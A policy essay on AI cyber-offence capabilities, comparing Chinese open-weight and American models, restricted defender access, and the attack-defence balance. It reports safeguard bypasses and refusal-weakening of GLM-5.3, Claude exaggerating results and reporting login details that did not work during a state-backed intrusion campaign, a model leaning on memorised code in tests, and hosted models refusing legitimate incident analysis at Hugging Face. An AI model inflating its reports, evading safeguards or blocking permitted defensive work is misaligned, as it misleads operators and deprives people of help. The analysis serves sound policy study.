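### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement arises because some tests measure skill and others measure reliability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's technical depth on isolated tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 finished none of the multi-stage scenarios, and all three American models did better on them. It often completed an early stage and then failed to build on it.

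Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose a model has to complete 32 equally hard steps in a row and cannot recover from a failure. A model that succeeds at 93% of steps will finish the whole attack about 10% of the time (0.93^32), while one that succeeds at 99% will finish 72% of the time. These rates are close to those of Kimi K3 and the best American models, respectively, on "The Last Ones", although models in real attempts can retry a failed step. A short test might barely show the difference between two such models.

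Failures on a range are also hard to interpret. AISI notes that a model may stop because it cannot solve the next security problem or because it loses track of a long plan. Better general training might fix the second weakness without teaching the model anything new about hacking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes much of Kimi K3's progress over GLM-5.2 to this kind of improvement, such as better recovery from failed approaches. Kimi K3 still finished none of Irregular's hardest tests, in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real products.

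The four-month lag in exploit development is also based on Z.ai's model alone. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% in Anthropic's tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Moonshot and Tencent are already reducing their models' offensive abilities before release, and the lag could grow considerably if Z.ai did the same.

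CAISI combines test results into a single scale to reduce the effect of any one test. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points ahead would solve about 91%. But Kimi K3's position on the scale came only from ExploitBench, where it did badly, and UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than the other models. Tests by software companies can give a different impression. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

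Models can also remember answers. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source code. The model had probably seen the original code in training. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs it provided an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Closed models also rely on memory, so this may not change the lag much, but it makes such tests less informative about how well a model would examine private software it has never seen.

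AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because its staff did not tune their set-up to get the models' best performance, as a determined attacker might. Anthropic's and Z.ai's results may overestimate them, since Z.ai has a model to promote and Anthropic wants tighter limits on Chinese developers. Their results are more credible where they agree with the government's estimate, as Anthropic's finding of rough equivalence with Mythos Preview does.

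### What the simulations leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders to watch the network or disconnect computers that behave strangely, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure the exercise can be completed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

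The lack of active defenders in the simulation matters especially for unreliable models. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who can try 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one success. In the simulation, each attempt starts afresh. Against a real company, failed attempts could alert the security staff, who might then block the way in before a later attempt succeeded. A more reliable model needs fewer attempts, so active defenders could make the American lead more valuable than the simulation suggests, though tests without defenders can't measure by how much.

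The second big omission is the effect of safeguards on the comparison with American models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. The measured lag is therefore right for comparing what governments, developers and approved security teams can do, but not what an ordinary criminal can do. If Claude refuses to write an exploit and GLM-5.3 writes it, GLM-5.3 may be the better tool for him even though it is the weaker model.

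Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals and found that the model could still do most of its normal work. American safeguards can fail too, as the reported bypass of Fable 5 in June suggested, but the developer can repair them and close the accounts of people who bypass them.

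We can learn even less from the tests about how much expertise a human attacker still needs. In one session, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read a victim's files. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. That attention came from professionals who knew what to ask for and could recognise a useful answer, so a beginner might get much less from the same model.

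### What attackers have actually used

The best-known case involved an American model, Anthropic's Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, and two months later it said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

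A Chinese state group used Claude for cyberattacks, and Anthropic caught it. The group could presumably have run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own computers, where no American company would have seen it. Its choice suggests that it thought a better model was worth the risk, although it may also have valued the convenience of Anthropic's software.

They would have less reason to take that risk now. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber ranges, and Opus 4.5 came out two months after Anthropic detected the campaign. By June 2026, a similar group could download a model that was probably at least as good at this work as the Claude models available in September 2025, and no provider could have stopped the group from using it by closing an account.

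Other attackers have used much weaker models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on LameHug, malicious software linked to the Russian state group APT28. According to Infosecurity Magazine, LameHug relied on a small open-weight Qwen model accessed through Hugging Face. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial. People had scripted the attack in advance, and the model handled only small parts of it.

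CrowdStrike, an American security company, has also described DeepSeek-assisted attacks in 14 countries. DeepSeek's models trailed the American frontier in the government tests of both 2025 and 2026, so these attackers evidently found a weaker model useful. The number of countries indicates how widely they operated but not how much the model helped, since "assisted" can cover anything from translating a message to planning part of an attack. The attacks might have succeeded without AI, and a better model might have made them more damaging.

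Known cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic can study misuse of Claude because the requests pass through its servers. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators have to infer its use from any traces the attackers leave. Public reports may therefore undercount attacks that use downloaded models.

These cases show that attackers can get some help without a frontier model, but GTG-1002's choice suggests that at least one capable group wanted more than the open models of its day could give. Whether an attacker needs a better model depends largely on the target. Kimi K3 might be good enough for a criminal attacking a small company with outdated software. An intelligence agency might want to turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into full control of the target. Kimi K3 produced no complete exploit of this kind in July's tests, but GLM-5.3, which came out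 a month later, succeeded in about one in eight attempts.

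## Whether restricting access gives defenders a head start

When Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, no open-weight model could match it at turning flaws into working exploits. GLM-5.3 came close in August, so for four months those organisations could search their own software with a better tool than most attackers had. Giving defenders this kind of head start is the main security argument for restricting a model whose abilities will spread anyway.

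### What defenders can do with a few months

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for flaws. But once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, attackers cannot use that flaw, however good their next model is. Defenders therefore keep some of the benefit of early access after everyone else catches up.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, gives examples of the flaws that needed repair. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, describes the danger as temporary. Models already find flaws quickly while people still repair them slowly, but developers should eventually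 be able to catch most mistakes before release.

The argument assumes that withholding a model delays attackers more than it delays the defenders who are left out, and that the selected defenders finish their repairs in time. The mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats these two assumptions separately.

### Who finds a substitute first

If a developer restricts a model, sophisticated attackers and excluded defenders each look for an adequate substitute. Both might build one, get access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release, and the attackers might also steal one. Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ (lambda), at which it finds a substitute, so the expected wait is 1/λ. Rates from separate routes add up, so an attacker who expects to wait a year to steal a model and a year for a comparable foreign release expects to wait six months for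 whichever comes first.

Commey then adds up the time for which each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate, ρ (rho):

discounted access time = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This quantity rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access time than the excluded defenders if and only if the attackers' rate is higher. In Commey's illustrative case, attackers wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17. At a discount rate of 0.35 a year, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, a difference of about two months.

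An intelligence agency may well obtain restricted AI capabilities sooner than a hospital, which can't steal weights or open thousands of false accounts. But defenders can also get them first, as when a large software company can afford to build its own tools and a criminal gang can't.

Commey assumes that the two groups' waits are independent, which fits open-weight releases badly. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day, but some could put it to use sooner than others. A state hacking group with the hardware could start at once, while a bank might first need its lawyers and security staff to approve a Chinese model. Commey extends the analysis to allow for such delays. In that version, immediate release with safeguards beats a head start for selected defenders only when defenders as a whole put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers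 do.

### Why this does not settle the case for open release

Commey argues that even if attackers find substitutes faster, it does not follow that the developer should publish the model and let everyone defend themselves. One reason is that casual attackers lack the skill or patience to find a substitute.

With the same illustrative rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year of restriction, and an excluded defender has a 50% chance. Publication raises both to 100%, so it adds 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. But an attacker who would never have found a substitute gains 100 points. If there are many such attackers and they do a lot of damage, publication can make things worse even though it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers.

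Publishing a model is also irreversible, while a developer that restricts a model too tightly can admit more users later. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, in which case wider access can do more harm than good even if attackers gain less access than defenders.

Commey compares four policies: permanent restriction, a head start followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and immediate release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrowing or widening the ranges moved permanent restriction's share from 7.7% to 32.3%. The effect of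 casual misuse is more informative, as permanent restriction was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse and 38.2% in the highest.

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for a restricted model, restricting access takes nothing from that state. The only security reason left for restriction is then to stop casual attackers and rare disasters. GLM-5.3 has probably given many states an adequate substitute for the abilities of Mythos Preview, though not for those of Anthropic's later models.

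### The chance of finishing in time

A head start helps only if the selected defenders install protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it to the public. Let μ be the rate at which a defender finishes installing protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the number of months until public release.

The chance that the defender finishes at around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from the start to τ gives:

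∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that the defender would finish before every attacker if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that the defender or an attacker finishes before the release date.

For an illustration, take an expected wait of 5.5 months for attackers, the middle of the AI Security Institute's four-to-seven-month estimate of the cyber lag, and public release after six months. If the defender needs three months on average, μ is 1/3 and λ is 1/5.5, and the chance is:

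0.647 × (1 − e^(−3.09)) ≈ 0.62

If the defender needs 12 months on average, the chance falls to about 25%. The table shows the results for other values, which are also illustrative.

| Average time to deploy protection | Public release after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 months | 51% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| 12 months | 17% | 25% | 30% | 31% |

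Keeping the model restricted for longer than six months hardly helps, because attackers have usually found a substitute by then. Faster repairs help much more. A company that cut its average repair time from 12 months to three would gain more than from any extension of the restriction.

Even a 62% chance may not be reassuring. If it applied to every selected organisation, 38% of them would still be exposed when the head start ended, and attackers could concentrate on those.

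The assumption of constant rates is doubtful. It implies that attackers who are still looking for a substitute have the same 17% chance of finding one every month, including the first. Training a comparable model takes time, so a substitute is probably much less likely in the first month than in the fifth. If attackers always got one after exactly 5.5 months, the defender's chance of deploying first would rise from 62% to 84% when deployment takes three months on average, and from 25% to 37% when it takes 12 months.

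Deployment doesn't happen at a constant rate either. The formula gives the slower defender a 25% chance of finishing in time only because it assumes that some such defenders finish within weeks, even though they take 12 months on average. If all of them took 12 months, none would finish in time.

### Who was admitted

Anthropic's launch partners in April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

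The same announcement estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were no more than about one in a thousand of those. That ratio understates the programme's reach, since a repair by Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. But repairs to other organisations' code give little help to a hospital with badly configured machines and software written for it alone.

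The later members also had less time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about ten weeks later, so the later members had a head start of at most ten weeks over that model. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could begin.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals. Its publicly available models block most cyber work, and the enlarged Cyber Verification Program relaxes those blocks in three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the conditions:

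| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks as well | Organisations only | Possibly a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Tests on power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and similar targets | A small group of organisations; existing Glasswing members move here | Jointly with the US government |

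Anthropic tested the access tiers with 50 attempts at simulated attacks by Claude Opus 5.5. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is practically the same success rate as with no safeguards. Preventing misuse by approved red teams therefore depends mostly on how well Anthropic vets and monitors them.

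### How many flaws they found and how many they fixed

Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But the members' total comes from only 33 survey reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. It also counts flaws found, so it doesn't measure how much safer the members have become.

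Some members fixed many vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

Open-source software is easier to check from outside because Anthropic publishes a running tally of flaws found and fixed. As of 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%. In May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, or 14%.

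Critics have used a lower figure. Security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported this as the result of the whole project. That goes too far because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without any entry appearing in the ledger. Comparing the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws is also misleading, since nobody had reported most of them to a maintainer.

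Even so, 12% is low. Maintainers are often volunteers, and several told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of time. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Many of the reports also need checking, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

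Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. With that patch time and no public release, the formula gives defenders a 92% chance of beating the attackers. But by then maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them, and the average presumably leaves out the unpatched ones. It also excludes the time users take to install a patch. By convention, finders publish the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. Two weeks to write a patch and 45 days to install it would make about two months.

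The tally suggests that patching is much slower. Suppose the 5,087 reports had been with maintainers for three months on average, which is a guess. At a constant rate, fixing 12% in three months implies an average of almost two years per flaw. With the same 5.5-month wait for attackers and a six-month window, the chance of a patch in time would be about 14%, not counting the time to install it. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports were mistaken and Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair. But the 12-month case in the table looks more realistic for open-source software than the three-month one.

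A company repairing its own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so part of the defensive work didn't depend on restricted access. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complains that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for anyone to check its figures. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models. The exploit tests are better evidence of a lead, since Mythos Preview outperformed every other model at turning known flaws into attacks.

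VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. That could mean the flaws were fixed in time, or that attackers had easier ways in. Anthropic (2026) said in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI later traced the attack mostly to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events.

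The team first tried leading American models through their developers' services, according to Commey. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code, which the safeguards classified as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence, some of it sensitive, from reaching an outside AI company.

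Clement Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", AsiaOne reports. In the same article, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models elsewhere.

This is a clear case of Commey's first result, although Hugging Face already had access to the American models and needed a substitute because they wouldn't do this task. GLM-5.2 was adequate for it, even though it trailed the American models in most cyber tests. Hugging Face found this substitute quickly because it had skilled engineers and suitable hardware. A small hospital in the same position might have had nobody who could set up a model of that size.

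A single incident can't show how often safeguards block legitimate work. Hugging Face didn't name the companies whose models refused, and nobody repeated the analysis with a more permissive model for comparison. The incident also doesn't show that publishing the weights of American models would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work those models refuse.

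### The case for better vetted access

Within days of the attack becoming public, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told AsiaOne that American developers should decide more carefully who gets which abilities, without giving up safeguards. On this view, the July refusals were a fault in how developers granted access, and developers can correct it without publishing any weights.

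Toh and Jain (2026) develop this position into a general scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Weak models would be open to everyone, stronger ones would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest, through services that log their use. A regulator or independent body would set the tiers. Toh and Jain's main reason is that a developer keeps control over a hosted model but not over a downloaded copy. They present no data on how well such a scheme would work.

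Even some critics of restriction accept part of this argument. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restriction alone pushes users towards smuggled hardware, foreign providers and private copies that nobody can monitor. Subsidised access to monitored services would keep more users where someone can audit their activity, though those who want to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers open weights combined with controls built into the chips.

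Anthropic's October tiers address several of the objections raised by the July incident. Defense Access explicitly covers incident investigation, and Anthropic has promised eligible companies a way to keep stored data in cloud systems they control. But the review takes a few days, which is too slow for a company that applies during a break-in, so companies would have to enrol in advance. Commey suggests an emergency mode that gives identified responders temporary access for a single case, with records that nobody can secretly alter. A provider could also give infrastructure operators a vetted model to run themselves without publishing it.

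Vetted access works less well for defenders abroad. The US government helps choose who gets the highest tier, and its order in June cut every defender off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. A bank in Mumbai that relied on vetted access would have to trust both Anthropic and the US government to keep it enrolled during a crisis, whereas it could run GLM-5.3 without permission from either.

Better vetting also does little about slow repairs. An open-source maintainer with 50 unread reports needs help handling them more than a stronger model to find more flaws. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund through which Anthropic has moved some of its support towards repairs. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can write and test patches, but maintainers can't use the credits to pay volunteers to review the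 patches. In July, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check reported flaws and pass the important ones to defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure. It gave no figures for how quickly those defenders repair the flaws.

Commey recommends ending a head start when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a set date. A developer could do this with its own model, but it can't make Z.ai or Moonshot wait until the patches are ready.

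## How wider possession would change the balance between cyber attack and defence

Once a foreign developer publishes a model as good as the one selected defenders have been using, attackers and defenders work with similar tools. Many people expect this to favour attackers, because they need only one way in while defenders have to guard them all. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars lean towards thinking that computer networks favour attack, but decades of debate have not produced a consensus.

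### Costs and skills on each side

Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argues that a balance exists only between two particular organisations, for a particular kind of operation, so it makes little sense to ask which side a technology favours in general. To assess the balance, one subtracts the cost of an attack from its value to the attacker, does the same for the defence, and compares the results.

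The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* uses Stuxnet as its main example. The United States and Israel used this malicious software to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. According to the paper, it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. The most expensive part was finding out how the centrifuges worked. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so a model that is good at breaking into computers would not find it on them. But both sides valued Iran's programme at far more than they spent, so a determined state might pay for such an operation again.

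The defender's costs depend heavily on how well it manages its systems. It can examine its whole network, check code before using it and install updates promptly. Slayton attributes most failures of defence to organisations that do these things badly. If both sides get the same model, each can find flaws more cheaply, but the defender gains nothing until somebody repairs them.

Comparing one attacker with one defender can miss damage that spreads beyond the two. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* therefore distinguishes a "systemwide" view from the study of rival states. In 2017 the WannaCry software spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused losses of more than $4 billion, although its makers collected about $250,000 in ransom.

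### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The two search independently, so the attacker can expect to keep:

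A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender hasn't found. If each finds five, that number rises to 2.5, and if each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9. More effort by both sides therefore favours attack at first, when they mostly find different flaws, but favours defence later, when the defender has missed few. Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so two sides that share an improving model would follow the same pattern.

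Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, and two copies of one model might overlap a great deal, which would help the defender. But programmers keep adding flaws, and defence wins in the long run only if defenders find them faster than new ones appear. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little expertise are now using AI to write software that ends up in company systems.

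The model also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a share r in time, the attacker has A × (1 − rD/N) usable flaws. The table applies this formula to a system with 1,000 flaws. Its last column sets r at 12%, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports that open-source maintainers had acted on by November 2026.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs half | If it repairs 12% |
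|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 | 803 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 880 |

Consider software with N flaws, where the defender repairs a share r of those it finds. If both sides search with equal effort, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks when each side has found N/(2r). If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, that number never starts to fall, and better tools keep helping the attacker however good they become. Overlap between the two searches doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can still use any flaw that the defender has found but not repaired.

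### The United States and China

Both countries have skilled attackers and can train their own models, so neither can deny the other a capability for long. When either attacks the other's best-defended networks, the outcome depends mostly on which country is ahead, and that lead could matter more as both improve.

Suppose two rival countries each have 1,000 flaws in their software, and the leading country finds 90 flaws in each country's software while its rival finds 70. If both repair every flaw they find at home, the leader can use about 84 flaws against its rival, and the rival can use about 64 against the leader. If better models raise the numbers found to 900 and 700, the leader can use 270 and the rival 70. The ratio of the leader's usable flaws to the rival's rises from 1.3 to nearly four, although the leader still finds only about 30% more flaws.

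That advantage depends on repairs. If each country repaired only 12% of the flaws it found, the leader would have about 824 usable flaws and the rival 624, and the ratio would return to 1.3. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). But a better model defends American networks only where someone uses it and acts on the results.

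Many valuable targets are not well defended. In 2017 Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. They used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program for building websites. Its developers had announced the flaw in March, and Equifax patched most of its systems within days but overlooked an old application. The attack began in May, and Equifax didn't notice it for 76 days. An attacker doesn't need the best tools against a target like that, so a Chinese model six months behind the best US models would be enough.

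### A middle power that can lose access

A country that relies on hosted American models could have excellent defences until Washington withdraws access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a country to an under-resourced company, because its adversaries may have frontier models while its own defenders don't. Here too, the outcome depends on how far one side's models are ahead of the other's, and a foreign government can change that at short notice.

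The harm from a cut-off depends on its timing and length. Defenders keep the repairs they have already made, so a short interruption in quiet times would do little damage. During an attack, the same interruption could leave security staff without the tool they use to trace the intruder. In a long cut-off, the harm builds up as new software brings new flaws. For example, defenders might find and repair 900 of every 1,000 flaws before the cut-off but only 700 afterwards, with an older downloaded model. An attacker who finds 90% of all flaws, including 90% of those the defenders miss, could then exploit 270 instead of 90.

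The attacker could be a third state that waits for a quarrel between the middle power and Washington, then strikes once Washington withdraws the model. A downloaded model limits the middle power's loss, but still leaves it worse off than before.

### Regional rivals with the same downloaded model

If two neighbouring states both run GLM-5.3 on their own chips, neither has a better model than the other, and no foreign government can cut off either state's access by closing an account. The model's capability determines how much damage each can do, while differences in skill and computing power determine which suffers more. A state with ten times as many chips, for example, can search ten times as much code for vulnerabilities with the same model.

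Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that attack would benefit first if both sides start from a low level. Neither side will have searched much of its own software, so each new flaw one side finds will probably be one the other has missed. If both sides used the same AI model, they would find more of the same flaws, which would help whichever side repairs faster.

Two rival states with copies of the same model probably both depend on imported software such as Windows, which only its maker can repair. If one state reports a flaw to Microsoft, it protects its rival as well as itself. If it keeps the flaw secret for use in attacks, it leaves its own ministries exposed, and the rival may use its copy of the model to find the flaw too. Slayton criticises states for stockpiling flaws because it leaves their own infrastructure open to attack, but two rivals who distrust each other may do it anyway.

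### Criminals and under-resourced organisations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that people debating the offence–defence balance overlook most companies because they assume defenders will invest as the threat grows. "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. The British government found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and that 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

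Many of these organisations have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of earning £20,000, an expected return of £200. A criminal whose labour costs £1,000 per attempt would lose money on average. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a model's full attempt at a simulated attack on a business cost about £65. At that price the criminal would expect to make £135 per attempt, before the costs of collecting and hiding the money.

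When criminals attack poorly defended organisations, the absolute capability of the criminals' model decides the outcome. It only needs to be good enough to exploit old, well-known flaws, and a better model in San Francisco doesn't protect a clinic that hasn't installed last month's updates. Such organisations can benefit indirectly when they buy from a cloud provider that maintains its own software, but Murphy and Stone note that many also run custom systems, which the provider's fixes don't cover. They expect most of these organisations to spend more on security only after an attack has hurt them.

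Murphy and Stone's August 2025 argument assumed that criminals would get capable models that would help them. That assumption is much better supported now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards. It is harder to tell how many additional attacks have followed.

### Why diffusion could be destabilising

Wider possession increases the number of possible attackers. It also lets them work where no provider can see them, so investigators depend on whatever traces the victim can find.

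Those traces may also reveal less about who the attacker is. Analysts identify attackers partly by the tools they reuse, the hours they work and how they name files. Murphy and Stone expect AI to write new exploits for each attack, work around the clock and leave few signs of its operator's habits. They concede that defenders will develop new methods of attribution, but expect attackers to benefit first.

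Deterrence is weaker when a government doesn't know whom to punish. Governments also restrain hackers on their own soil when an attack causes trouble abroad. Russian officials, for example, were reportedly unhappy with the group blamed for shutting down an American fuel pipeline in 2021. Governments will find this harder if they can't identify the hackers. AI does less to disguise an attacker's motive than their identity, so an attack that would benefit only one state may still point to that state.

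Faster repairs give attackers more reason to break in early. Suppose a state wants an exploit to use in a crisis a year from now. If defenders have a 2% chance each month of finding and repairing the flaw, the exploit has a 78% chance of still working by then (0.98^12). If AI raises the monthly chance of repair to 20%, the exploit's chance of still working falls to 7%, so the state has reason to break in now and install a hidden way back in.

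The victim of a cyber intrusion may take it for preparation for war. Slayton points out that spying and attack look much the same from inside a network, because they differ in what the intruder intends. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states feel more threatened, and more tempted to attack first, when attack is easy. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that other scholars expect some physical conflicts to become less likely when cyber attack has the advantage, so even a clear shift towards attack might not make war more likely.

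### Why it could be steadying

Wider possession also gives defenders tools that no foreign government can withdraw, so no state can weaken all the others' defences by cutting off a service.

Rivals also use much of the same software, which gives them some reason to repair it. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years. After hackers leaked the agency's exploit, the WannaCry ransomware spread through the same flaw, and American prosecutors later attributed the attack to North Korea. If many states use similar models to search the same code, several of them are more likely to find the same flaw. Keeping it secret then becomes less useful and more dangerous, so more governments might report what they find.

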